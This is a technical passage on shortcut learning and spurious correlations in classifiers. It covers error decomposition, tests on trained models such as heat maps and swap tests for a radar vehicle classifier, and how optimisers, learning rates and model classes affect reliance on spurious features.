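Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, derive how much such reliance adds to a model's error. Divide the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, and let h(c, s) be the model's output and *y* the correct value. Let h̄(c) be the output averaged over the spurious part for a given core part. Then, in the data met in use,

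E[(h(c, s) − y)²] = E[(h̄(c) − y)²] + E[(h(c, s) − h̄(c))²]

The squared error in use equals the error of the averaged predictor plus the variation that the spurious feature causes. That variation is never negative, so removing it cannot increase the error.

The equation holds as long as the spurious feature *s* adds no information about *y* beyond what the core feature *c* gives when the classifier is in use. Expanding the square leaves a third term, −2·E[Cov(h, y | c)], which measures whether the output *h* and the correct value *y* still move together when *c* is fixed. With *c* fixed, the output varies only with *s*, so if *s* adds no information about *y*, the covariance is zero and the term disappears. If the ground still gives some real information about the vehicle, the term is not zero, and using the ground may reduce the error.

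This can be calculated for the earlier example of a noisy radar signature, where the background matched the vehicle in 95 per cent of training images and the signature matched it in 90 per cent. Let *y* be 1 for a tank and 0 for a truck, and suppose that, in use, the background is unrelated to the vehicle. When the signature indicates a tank, the classifier gives "tank" a probability of 0.994 on one background and 0.321 on the other. Each output is 0.336 from their average of 0.658, so the variation is 0.336², or 0.113. The averaged predictor has a squared error of 0.149, so the total is 0.262. Reliance on the background therefore accounts for 43 per cent of the error.

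On data like the training set, the same classifier has an error of only 0.036, because the ground is still informative there and the condition fails. A new classifier trained on the signature alone would have an error of 0.090 on both kinds of data. That error is also lower than the averaged predictor's 0.149, because the original classifier gave the signature too little weight.

The variation does not involve *y*, so engineers can estimate it without labels. They need to show the model the same vehicle on many grounds, in the proportions expected in use, and measure how much its output varies.

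Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two programs, BIPOP CMA-ES or Adaptive Nelder–Mead, would do better at finding the lowest value of a given mathematical function. Both programs try inputs and use the resulting values only to see which is lower. Stretching the scale of the values unevenly, without changing their order, therefore leaves every step of the search unchanged, but it alters 23 of the 59 measurements that the models received about each function. The team calls this the Rubber Ruler Test.

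The training set contained 2,400 variants of 24 standard functions, and the test set contained 240 others, used both before and after stretching. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Type of model | All measurements, original | All measurements, stretched | The 36 unaffected measurements only |
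|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Stretching did not change the correct answer for any of the 240 functions, so the fall must come from information that the two programs ignore. The models used measurements that stretching affects, even though they also had the 36 that it doesn't. A test on the original functions alone would have favoured the models with all the measurements.

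The fall is well supported, but there is weaker evidence that these models end up worse than models restricted to the unaffected measurements. When the team allowed for a different choice of the 24 functions, the interval for that comparison included zero. The 23 measurements are also not purely spurious. Recomputing all the measurements from ranks instead of values gave 0.66 both before and after stretching, so some of the 23 contain lasting information. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the equation's condition therefore fails for the 23 measurements as a whole. Their argument applies only to the part of the information that loses its relation to the answer.

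The original test set in the same study contained new variants of functions that were also in the training set. When the team used a whole-group split, leaving out each function entirely, R² was negative in all 36 combinations of methods they tried, with medians between −0.94 and −0.16. The rank-based versions also failed, although stretching does not affect them. This split showed that none of the models could handle a new kind of function, but only the stretching test identified the spurious information.

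### Tests on the trained model

Heat maps are the most familiar way to inspect a classifier. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the gradient, or how much the score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, uses a later layer of the network and marks broader regions that raise the score. Dietterich's students used a heat map to find the bubbles around their insects. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a comparison of correction methods, notes that audits with such tools have repeatedly found unexpected failures in accurate models.

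Each heat map explains the classification of one image, and nobody can study thousands of them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed using a computer to cluster the maps, so that a person could inspect a few examples of each strategy the classifier uses. If a radar network recognised most trucks by the vehicle and some by one corner of the field, the second set of maps should form its own cluster. The inspector does not need to suspect a particular feature in advance, but must be able to recognise a strange pattern.

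*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar search of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers split the network's score for each class into components that vary among that class's training images. For each component, a person viewed the five training images with the highest values, their heat maps, and a synthetic image generated to maximise the component. The person marked the component as spurious if these images consistently showed something other than the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000.

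The search found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One was the bird feeder in the hummingbird class, visible in about 15 per cent of the training images. Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that showed a spurious feature without the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird, and found that four ImageNet networks still predicted the class. This confirms the finding without relying on heat maps. The method works because people recognise objects such as bird feeders, but an analyst may not see anything odd in a synthetic patch of radar clutter.

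Le and colleagues examined individual neurons. For neuron *i* and image *j*, they computed a Grad-CAM map of where the neuron responded and kept only the strongest region, b_ij. They also needed a mask m_j, an outline of the suspect feature in that image. The *neuron spurious score* is the share of the neuron's region that lies inside the mask, averaged over *N* images:

s_i = (1/N) Σ_j [ Σ(b_ij ⊙ m_j) / Σ b_ij ]

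The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, so the upper sum counts the pixels they share. If 30 of the 40 pixels in a neuron's region fall on the patch in one image, and 10 of 50 do in another, the neuron's score is the average of 0.75 and 0.20, or 0.475.

In the last layer of the ResNet18 trained on ISIC, neurons' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch, and those below 0.2 to the lesion. Neurons in between responded to one or the other depending on the image. When the team disconnected every neuron above 0.7, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37 to 40 per cent. When they also retrained the final layer on equal numbers from each group, accuracy reached 56 per cent, compared with 51 for retraining alone. The score finds neurons that respond to the patch, but much of the model's reliance on the patch must pass through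 the mixed neurons. In vision transformers, another kind of image network, Le and colleagues found it harder to identify neurons that encode only the spurious feature.

The score also depends on how much of the image the suspected feature covers. A neuron that responded to random places would score about 0.1 for a patch covering a tenth of the image and about 0.8 for clutter covering four-fifths of it. A score of 0.7 in a radar image with that much clutter may therefore be no evidence of reliance on the clutter, so engineers should compare each score with the share of the image that the mask covers.

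### The limits of explanations

These methods have mostly succeeded when somebody already knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues tested how they perform when nobody does. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to a single class of training images. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They then compared explanations from networks that relied on the added signal with those from networks that did not.

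When an image contained the tag, heat maps usually highlighted it for networks that relied on it. But they also tended to highlight it for networks that did not, which would cause false alarms. No heat-map method reliably showed when a network relied on the blur.

The result for an unsuspected signal is harder to interpret. In this case the engineer sees only images without the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the two networks' maps of those images were. Three of the four heat-map methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but an engineer has only one network and would not know what the other map looked like. Even a second network would not make the comparison conclusive, because *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) found that two networks trained identically on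 clean data already produce different explanations, although networks trained with a shortcut differed more.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about possible spurious signals.

| Explanation shown (median rating) | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, reliant model | Warned, sound model | Warned, reliant model |
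|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A concept test measures how much the score for a class depends on a property, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples. Only participants who had been warned and had the concept test rejected the model that relied on the spurious feature. Participants who saw heat maps rated that model one point below the sound one, whether or not they had been warned, but their median rating of 3 suggests hesitation rather than rejection. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) object in *ICON Decomposition* that current concept tests examine one concept at a time and flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome.

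Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied directly in the same year with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which replaced the human judge with a second classifier. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then classified explanations from the other 60 networks. On simple drawn shapes, it was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heat maps and 80 to 89 per cent with influential training images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

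So the explanations contain information about reliance, though often in a form that people cannot see. This refutes the idea that explanations contain no trace of an unsuspected feature. But the judge could learn to read the explanations only because Cardozo and colleagues had chosen the artefact and trained dozens of networks to use it. The experiment does not give an engineer with a single network a way to find such a feature.

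*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a more practical comparison, in which engineers train a second network to predict a suspect attribute, such as the recording site for radar data. If the main classifier and the site classifier rank the regions of an image in a similar order of importance, the main classifier may be using the site. Engineers need a record of the site for this, but they don't need to mark the feature that reveals it.

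### Tests on the course of training

An easily learned spurious feature may show itself during training. Murali and colleagues look for it with *prediction depth*, the count of layers by which they measured the difficulty of the stacked pictures described earlier. They save the network's internal representation of many training images at every layer. For a new image, they find the most similar saved images at each layer and take a vote of their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the vote no longer changes:

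PD(x) = min { k : vote_k(x) = vote_i(x) for every later layer i }

One test of this used handwritten Japanese characters, each with an added white square whose position indicated the class. The squares reduced the mean depth from 5.3 layers to 1.1. A network trained with the squares got 8 per cent of ordinary characters right, compared with 98 per cent for one trained without them.

Chest X-rays were a more realistic case. In two collections where the sick and healthy patients came largely from different sources, many of a 121-layer network's predictions settled within the first four layers. Both tasks are hard for doctors, so Murali and colleagues were suspicious of such early predictions, and heat maps of those layers showed that the network was using areas outside the lungs. The warning sign was weaker in the pneumothorax data, which came from a single source. Many predictions settled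 at layer 88, but smaller groups settled at layers 4 and 40. Both smaller groups were visible after one pass through the training data, while the accuracy curve showed no problem.

Some core features are easy too, so a low depth does not prove that a classifier is using a spurious one. Telling a handwritten 0 from a 1 has a mean depth of 2.2 with no spurious feature present. The X-ray results were suspicious because the task was expected to be hard. Such expectations are much less reliable for radar, where a strong echo from a flat metal side may immediately separate two vehicles, even if an operator finds them hard to tell apart.

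Murali and colleagues formally define a spurious feature as harmful to a model if breaking its link with the label makes the label harder for that model to predict. This definition does not rely on expectation, but someone who can break the link must already know the feature, and could run a swap test instead. Prediction depth is therefore most useful for deciding which images to examine.

The method can also miss a harmful feature, because it assumes that spurious features do damage only when they are easier than the core feature, as they were in the stacked pictures of clothing and digits. But when the core feature is noisy, using a spurious feature improves the training objective, even if that feature takes many layers to extract.

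### A test plan for a radar vehicle classifier

Suppose engineers have trained a network to recognise ten types of vehicle in radar images, and when the network is in use the vehicles may be on any kind of ground. Before testing it, the engineers should count the images of each vehicle type by site, day and radar. If each type was recorded at only one site, as many types in MSTAR were, they cannot hold out sites or compare groups without new recordings.

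Researchers can train a new network on only the clutter, which is the echoes from the ground around the vehicle. They should exclude a wide margin around the vehicle and its shadow, because some of the vehicle's echoes land outside its outline. If the new network scores clearly above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, the ground could be used to identify the vehicle, and the next test is worth running. This score is not evidence that the original network relies on the ground.

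In the main test, the engineers make two edited copies of each test image by pasting the vehicle and its shadow onto ground clutter from another image. The control copy uses clutter from an image of the same vehicle type. The swapped copy uses clutter from a different type, with each of the other nine types used equally often. Both copies contain marks of editing, but only the swapped copy has misleading clutter, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much accuracy the classifier loses by relying on the clutter.

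The wrong answers provide a second check. If the network uses the ground, it should tend to predict the vehicle type that supplied the clutter. If the errors are unrelated to the clutter, they will match that type only one time in nine, or 11 per cent. Taking clutter from all nine types equally often matters because a network may predict one type more often than others when its confidence is low. The table gives three invented results.

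| Original images | Control copies | Swapped copies | Errors on swapped copies that name the clutter's usual vehicle | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 94% | 60% | 70% | Strong evidence of reliance on the ground |
| 97% | 62% | 60% | 12% | The editing disturbs the network, so the test is inconclusive |
| 97% | 95% | 94% | 11% | No sign of reliance on this ground |

The engineers should decide in advance how large a difference they will accept, and repeat the test on several networks trained from different starting weights. They should also report results for each vehicle type separately, since an average can hide a vehicle that the network recognises almost entirely from its background. The MSTAR test set has 195 to 274 images of each vehicle type, according to *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*. With 200 images, an accuracy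 near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so small differences for a single vehicle type may be due to chance.

If the network fails, a second test can show which property of the ground it uses. The engineers rescale the pasted clutter to match the brightness of the original. If accuracy recovers, the network was using brightness; otherwise, it was more likely using texture.

Heat maps and prediction depth can help find possible spurious features that the swap did not cover, such as a bright artefact from one radar. A heat map that marks clutter does not prove that the classifier relies on it. The class-activation paper evaluates maps partly by training new networks on only the marked regions, and these networks reached accuracies of 70 to 81 per cent on MSTAR. Since clutter also helps to identify those vehicles, a map could score well on that test by marking the ground.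 Any suspect feature found with a heat map should have its own swap test.

A network that passes the swap test still needs to be tested at a site, on a day and with a radar that were all absent from training. If it fails this second test, the engineers should look for another spurious feature, a change in the vehicles' own echoes, or too little variety in the training data. They can get the clearest evidence without editing any data, by recording a tank on one field, driving it to another, and recording it again from the same angle. If the network's classification changes, and changes back when the tank returns to the first field, the network is relying on the field.

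## Whether the optimiser and training settings matter

Even when the data and the network stay fixed, the training procedure may influence which features the network uses. Many different sets of weights let a large network fit the training data perfectly, including some that use the vehicle and others that use the ground. The main choices in training are the optimiser and the *learning rate*, which scales each change the optimiser makes to the weights.

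### How SGD, Adam and Muon differ

SGD is the oldest of the three optimisers compared here, and Adam has long been the usual default. Muon is newer, and developers have used it to train language models such as DeepSeek-V4. With η for the learning rate, their update rules are

SGD: w ← w − η·g

Adam: w ← w − η·m/√v

Muon: W ← W − η·U·Vᵀ, where G = U·S·Vᵀ

In the first two rules, *g* is the gradient for a single weight *w*, *m* is a running average of its recent gradients, and *v* is a running average of their squares. Muon updates a whole matrix of weights *W*. It adds up recent gradients in a matrix *G* and splits *G* into separate directions, whose strengths are the numbers in *S*. It then drops *S*, so every direction gets a step of the same size.

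Adam's updates depend more on how consistent a gradient is than on how large it is. If the gradient is steady at 0.9 for the weight on a strong feature and at 0.01 for the weight on a weak one, SGD changes the first weight 90 times as much as the second. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so both weights change by η. If the weak feature's gradient keeps switching sign between batches, *m* stays near zero while *v* does not, and Adam hardly moves that weight.

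*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how this changes the order of learning in a two-layer network whose output is a linear function of its input. Gradient descent learns the directions one at a time, and a direction of strength *s* takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all directions at the same speed and finishes each in time proportional to √s. If one direction is a quarter as strong as another, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn it as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long. Gradient descent's preference for the strongest pattern is a form of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of a training method to fit simple patterns first and sometimes only those.

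### Adam and SGD on digits with a coloured patch

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, tested whether Adam's more even learning reduces reliance on a spurious feature. They trained a two-layer network to separate handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s. Every 0 in the training set had a small red patch in one corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one. They swapped the colours in the test images, so a network that used only the patch would get every image wrong. The network classified 66.6 per cent of the test images correctly when trained with SGD and 86 per cent when trained with Adam.

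The team also trained a linear classifier on the same task and counted how often each network agreed with it. The SGD network did so on 95.5 per cent of the test images and the Adam network on 84 per cent. With only two classes, whenever a network and the linear classifier disagree, one of them must be right, so these figures imply that the linear classifier scored about 70 per cent. The SGD network was therefore slightly worse than the linear classifier, and the Adam network was right nearly every time it disagreed with it. The team used one learning rate for each optimiser, and the paper gives a single score for each, without the spread between runs.

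To explain the result, Vasudeva and colleagues analysed a two-class problem with points on a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The horizontal coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary that also uses the vertical coordinate makes fewer mistakes. They proved that gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary. A version of Adam without running averages uses only the sign of each part of the gradient. The vertical part is small but not zero, so this version takes equal steps in both directions and learns a bent boundary.

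The proof assumes unlimited data and fixed output weights. It also replaces the logistic loss with a linear one, so examples keep affecting the weights even after the network classifies them well. The advantage it describes is therefore separate from gradient starvation. In simulations of this setting, Adam's accuracy was higher by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Both coordinates are useful evidence, so the theorem shows that Adam uses more features, but not that it prefers core features to spurious ones.

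The team measured worst-group accuracy on larger image tasks. The stacked pictures in the table show a handwritten digit above a car or truck. The vehicle is the core feature, and the digit matches the label in 95 per cent of training images.

| Task | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked pictures | 0.8% ± 0.4 | 14.2% ± 3.2 |
| Stacked pictures, final layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.0% ± 0.6 | 84.7% ± 0.2 |
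| Waterbirds | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature) | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |

Adam clearly did better on the stacked pictures, although it still misclassified six in seven examples from its worst group. The differences on the two collections of photographs are smaller than the spread between runs. The comparison there may also favour Adam, because the team tried four combinations of settings for it but took SGD's from earlier work. Adam led by 13 and 26 points on two collections of text, but SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower on the second, so SGD may simply have trained badly.

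The comparison on 50-bit strings was the fairest, because the team tuned the learning rate for both optimisers. A rule involving eight of the bits determined the label, and one other bit matched the label 90 per cent of the time. After training, the team retrained the final layer to recover the eight-bit rule from the network's internal state. The correlation between the recovered rule and the true one was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam. With three other choices of starting weights, SGD reached between 0.75 and 0.79 and Adam between 0.84 and 0.89. Adam was ahead every time, but much of the original gap came from the starting weights.

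### When SGD does better than Muon

If Adam and Muon learn weak features sooner, they should also learn a weak spurious feature sooner. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Each training image had one extra lit pixel, whose position always indicated the digit. They trained a small convolutional network with each optimiser, using the best of several learning rates, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

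With the pixel at its default brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. When the pixel and the digit disagreed, the fully trained SGD network more often classified the image by the digit, and the Muon network by the pixel. Both networks' last hidden layers held enough information to identify either feature, so the optimisers differed in how much weight the networks gave each one. As the team made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD. Muon also overtook SGD when the team left the pixel out of 5 or 10 per cent of the training images. Adam, like Muon, did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint.

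Brightness can reverse the ranking, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a linear classifier separates two digits using 20 ordinary pixels, which each read +1 for one digit and −1 for the other, and one spurious pixel, which reads +*c* or −*c*. In the first step, SGD changes the spurious pixel's weight in proportion to *c*. The classifier multiplies that weight by *c* again, so the pixel's contribution grows with *c*². An optimiser that uses only the gradient's sign, as Adam does in its first step, changes every weight by the same amount, so the contribution grows with *c*.

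| Brightness of the spurious pixel (c) | Its share of the first step's effect, SGD | Its share, sign of the gradient only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 20% |

SGD exaggerates existing differences in strength between features, which helps when the core feature is stronger and does harm when the spurious feature is. Muon equalises directions rather than single weights, so the numbers would not carry over to it, but Dragutinović and colleagues explain their result in the same way. Their experiment therefore qualifies the case for Adam without contradicting it. Vasudeva and colleagues used a patch and stacked digits that were easy to learn, and a simplicity bias does the most harm in such cases.

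Muon can also miss a rule that several tasks share. In another experiment, the team trained a small Transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes, but never showed it steps of −2. The network trained with SGD could continue sequences with that step, but the one trained with Muon could not. SGD also failed when the team added common components such as layer normalisation.

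### Large learning rates

The learning rate can matter more than the choice of optimiser. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of learning rates until they classified every training image correctly. They raised the rate until training broke down or accuracy fell sharply. They tested each network on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label, except for CelebA, where they report worst-group accuracy.

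| Core feature / spurious feature | Network | Exceptions in training | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit's shape / its colour | ResNet18 | 2.5% | 68% | 92% |
| Left digit / brighter right digit | ResNet50 | 2.5% | 42% | 96% |
| Object in a photograph / digit beside it | ResNet18 | 10% | 26% | 48% |
| Object in a photograph / type of image damage | ResNet18 | 10% | 35% | 48% |
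| Parity of a long string of bits / of a short one | Fully connected | 10% | 55% | 86% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | Not controlled | 41% | 48% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, though a fully connected network on the coloured digits gained only about 3 points. The same trend appeared with Adam. With another optimiser, PSGD, changing only the learning rate raised a ResNet50's accuracy on the coloured digits from 24 to 93 per cent.

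These ranges weaken any comparison that gives each optimiser only one learning rate. Vasudeva and colleagues trained on their stacked pictures with SGD at a starting rate of 0.001, the lowest rate that Barsbey and colleagues tried with SGD and a ResNet18 on a ten-class version of the task. In that version, higher rates nearly doubled the accuracy. Some of Adam's lead on the stacked pictures may therefore come from a poor learning rate for SGD.

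Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates help by making the network very confident in its early mistakes. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature and misclassifies the exceptions, which are the examples where that feature points to the wrong class. A large learning rate makes the network's weights and scores grow quickly, so these confident mistakes dominate the loss. The effect resembles giving the exceptions extra weight, although nobody has labelled them.

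In the earlier example of 100 images, the ground matches the vehicle in 95 and is misleading in five. Suppose the network relies on the ground alone, and its score has the same size for every image.

| Size of the score | Exceptions' share of the loss | Exceptions' share of the pull on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 13% |
| 3 | 77% | 51% |
| 6 | 99% | 96% |

In this example, the five exceptions and the other 95 images push the weight on the ground in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel when the score reaches 2.94. With small steps, training can settle near that point and then memorise the exceptions. A large step can overshoot it, and the exceptions then outweigh the other images and force a large correction. That correction might weaken the network's use of the ground enough for it to learn the vehicle's outline.

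The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Across learning rates and datasets, networks did better on the unbiased test if the exceptions' share of the loss had reached a higher peak during training. But a large learning rate could raise both the peak and the test score without one causing the other. The timing of the benefit is at least consistent with the explanation. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, networks that trained at a high rate for the first 1,000 steps and then at a hundredth of that rate kept almost all of the high rate's benefit.

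### Batch size, weight decay and stopping time

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time for a ResNet18. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with each setting on three of the tasks above. For the first six rows, the lowest accuracies were 68 to 73 per cent on the coloured digits, 24 to 26 per cent on the photographs with digits, and 85 to 88 per cent on the paired digits. For the last row, the team kept the learning rate high and varied only the L2 penalty, and even the lowest accuracies were 92.2, 46.9 and 96.7 per cent.

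| Setting varied | Coloured digits | Photographs with digits | Paired digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| ASAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| L2 penalty with a high learning rate | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

*Momentum* carries part of each update into the next, *focal loss* makes hard examples count more, and *ASAM* looks for weights whose loss barely changes when they are altered slightly. For robustness alone, several settings do about as well as large learning rates. The paper argues for large learning rates partly because they also let engineers delete more of the network without losing accuracy.

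These settings may not all be separate remedies. Momentum of 0.99 multiplies the long-run effect of a steady gradient by 100, so it acts much like a higher learning rate. The gains from batch size seem to come from using fewer than the usual 100 images per batch, which makes each update noisier and gives more updates per pass through the data.

The L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With SGD this amounts to *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The penalty's success is surprising because, according to the maximum-margin argument, a preference for small weights favours large spurious features. That argument depends on the network being able to memorise exceptions with small weights, which may be harder with these images than with hundreds of random measurements. Accuracy on the coloured digits also varied by 18 points across the penalty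 strengths the team tried.

*Early stopping*, which means ending training before the loss stops falling, can help or harm depending on which feature the network learns first. In the experiment with the extra pixel, accuracy on plain digits peaked and then fell as the pixel gained influence, so stopping at the peak would have helped. In the experiment with strings of bits, the network trained with Adam learned the spurious bit early and later largely replaced it with the core rule, so stopping early would have done harm. Barsbey and colleagues found that once a network classified all the coloured digits correctly, further training hardly changed its accuracy on the unbiased test.

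An ordinary validation set is little help in choosing these settings, because it pairs the spurious feature with the same labels as the training data does. In the pixel experiment, accuracy stayed high on images like the training ones but fell on plain digits. Engineers would need some validation images in which the spurious feature is absent or misleading.

### From small images to sensor data

None of these three studies used radar, radio or gas-sensor recordings. Li and colleagues remarked that the optimiser affected their radar networks' use of clutter, so the choice plausibly matters for radar, but this remark does not establish which optimiser is better. The experiments on images suggest what that might depend on.

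One condition is the relative strength of the two features. A planted patch is small, identical in every image, and easy to make brighter or fainter. In a radar image, the vehicle is usually brighter than the ground, but the ground covers more pixels and has a varied texture, so it is hard to predict which of the two SGD's bias would favour. In radio fingerprinting, the hardware flaws may be much fainter than the echoes from the room. That resembles the bright-pixel case, so Adam or Muon might do better than SGD, but only an experiment could confirm it.

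If the proposed explanation is right, large learning rates also help only when the training data contains exceptions to the spurious pattern. Exceptions made up between 2.5 and 25 per cent of the datasets that Barsbey and colleagues built. In the wind-tunnel data, each gas was recorded on its own dates, so a classifier that relied on the dates might never make the confident mistakes that would correct it. The choice of optimiser could still matter there, as it did for the coloured patches and extra pixels, which also had no exceptions.

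Most of the image experiments also used a core feature that always gave the right label. Real sensor features are often noisy, and using the background can then lower the training loss, whichever optimiser the engineers choose.

To settle the question for a particular radar, engineers could train the same network with SGD, Adam and Muon, each at a wide range of learning rates and from several sets of starting weights. They would then run the swap test described earlier on each trained network. They should choose the learning rates on one set of swapped images and compare the optimisers on another, because otherwise the optimiser with the most trials could score best by luck.

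## Whether the model class matters

Besides an optimiser, engineers choose a *model class*, the family of functions from which training selects. Researchers have made conflicting claims about how much that choice matters. In the guide *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, Lones (2021) warns that more complex models have more capacity to overfit spurious correlations, which would make deep networks the riskiest choice. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) compared 89 image classifiers and concluded that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on how engineers train it. If so, changing the model would do little to reduce those biases.

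### A decision tree and a logistic regression

Each split in a decision tree uses the input that most reduces uncertainty about the label. The usual measure of uncertainty, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where *p* is the share of tanks in a group. An even mixture of tanks and trucks has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a group of tanks alone has 0.

In the earlier example of a noisy radar signature, the background agrees with the label in 95 per cent of images and the signature in 90 per cent, with independent errors. Splitting on the background removes 1 − H(0.95) = 0.71 bits of uncertainty, and splitting on the signature removes 1 − H(0.90) = 0.53. The tree therefore splits on the background first. Splitting next on the signature removes another 0.12 bits.

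| Background | Signature | Probability of "tank", one split | Probability of "tank", two splits | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank-like | Tank-like | 0.950 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Tank-like | Truck-like | 0.950 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Truck-like | Tank-like | 0.050 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Truck-like | Truck-like | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The second split changes the probabilities but not the decisions. A truck-like signature on a tank-like background still gets a 68 per cent probability of "tank". Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each clue, gives the same four probabilities, and so would a large neural network that minimised the same loss on enough data. All these models misclassify the same 5 per cent of images, the ones with a misleading background.

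The simplest model in the table, a tree with one split, relies most on the background. Moving a tank with a typical signature from gravel to grass lowers that tree's predicted probability of "tank" by 0.90, compared with 0.67 for the tree with two splits.

Extra complexity can help even more when the evidence about the vehicle is spread over several measurements. Suppose the radar gives three independent readings of the signature, each right 90 per cent of the time. A tree with one split still uses only the background, so it misclassifies every vehicle on misleading ground. The best model that combines the three readings with the background goes by the radar whenever all three readings agree, because their joint log-odds of 6.59 outweigh the background's 2.94. It correctly classifies 73 per cent of the vehicles on misleading ground.

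A spurious rule may need very little capacity, while the correct rule needs more. Lones's warning applies better when the core feature is sufficient by itself but a model can memorise the exceptions to the spurious rule instead of learning that feature, because a larger model can memorise more exceptions.

### What bagging and boosting change

Engineers usually combine many trees. *Bagging* trains each tree on a random resample of the data, then averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. This reduces errors caused by chance variation in the sample, but the background's advantage isn't due to chance. In 1,000 images, the background is right on about 50 more images than the signature, and resampling typically changes that difference by only about 12, so virtually every tree will split on the background first.

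A random forest also restricts each split to a random selection of the inputs, which can reduce reliance on the background. Suppose each tree has one split and receives either the background or the signature, with equal probability. Averaged over the trees, moving a typical tank from gravel to grass lowers the probability of "tank" from 0.925 to 0.475, a reliance of 0.45. The forest still follows the background, but narrowly, because 0.475 is just below 0.5. If the trees can grow until they have used both inputs, they give the same probabilities as in the table. Random selection also favours the feature that appears in more inputs, so it would increase reliance on the background if ten columns described the ground and only one described the vehicle.

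*Boosting* builds trees one after another and concentrates each new tree on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. In AdaBoost, an early version, the first one-split tree uses the background. The procedure then raises the weight of the misclassified 5 per cent of images until they make up half the total. At that point the background is no better than guessing, so the second tree uses the signature. The final classifier adds the two trees' votes with weights of

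½ ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.47 and ½ ln(0.90/0.10) = 1.10

These are exactly half the logistic regression weights, so the decisions are again the same. Boosting selects the signature at the second step but still weights the background more heavily.

Lones also recommends considering combinations of different kinds of model, because the strengths of one can sometimes make up for the weaknesses of another. That works when the models fail on different examples. If a tree, a logistic regression and a network all rely on the background, combining them would not correct the errors this causes.

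### When trees and linear models disagree

The model class can matter a great deal when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the linear classifier relied mainly on a large measurement that mismatched the label in 10 per cent of cases, even though a smaller measurement always matched it.

A decision tree trained on the same data should get every test example right. Its splits depend only on the order of the values, so making a measurement ten times larger has no effect. The perfect measurement removes 1 bit of uncertainty and the large one about 0.53, so the tree splits on the perfect one and stops.

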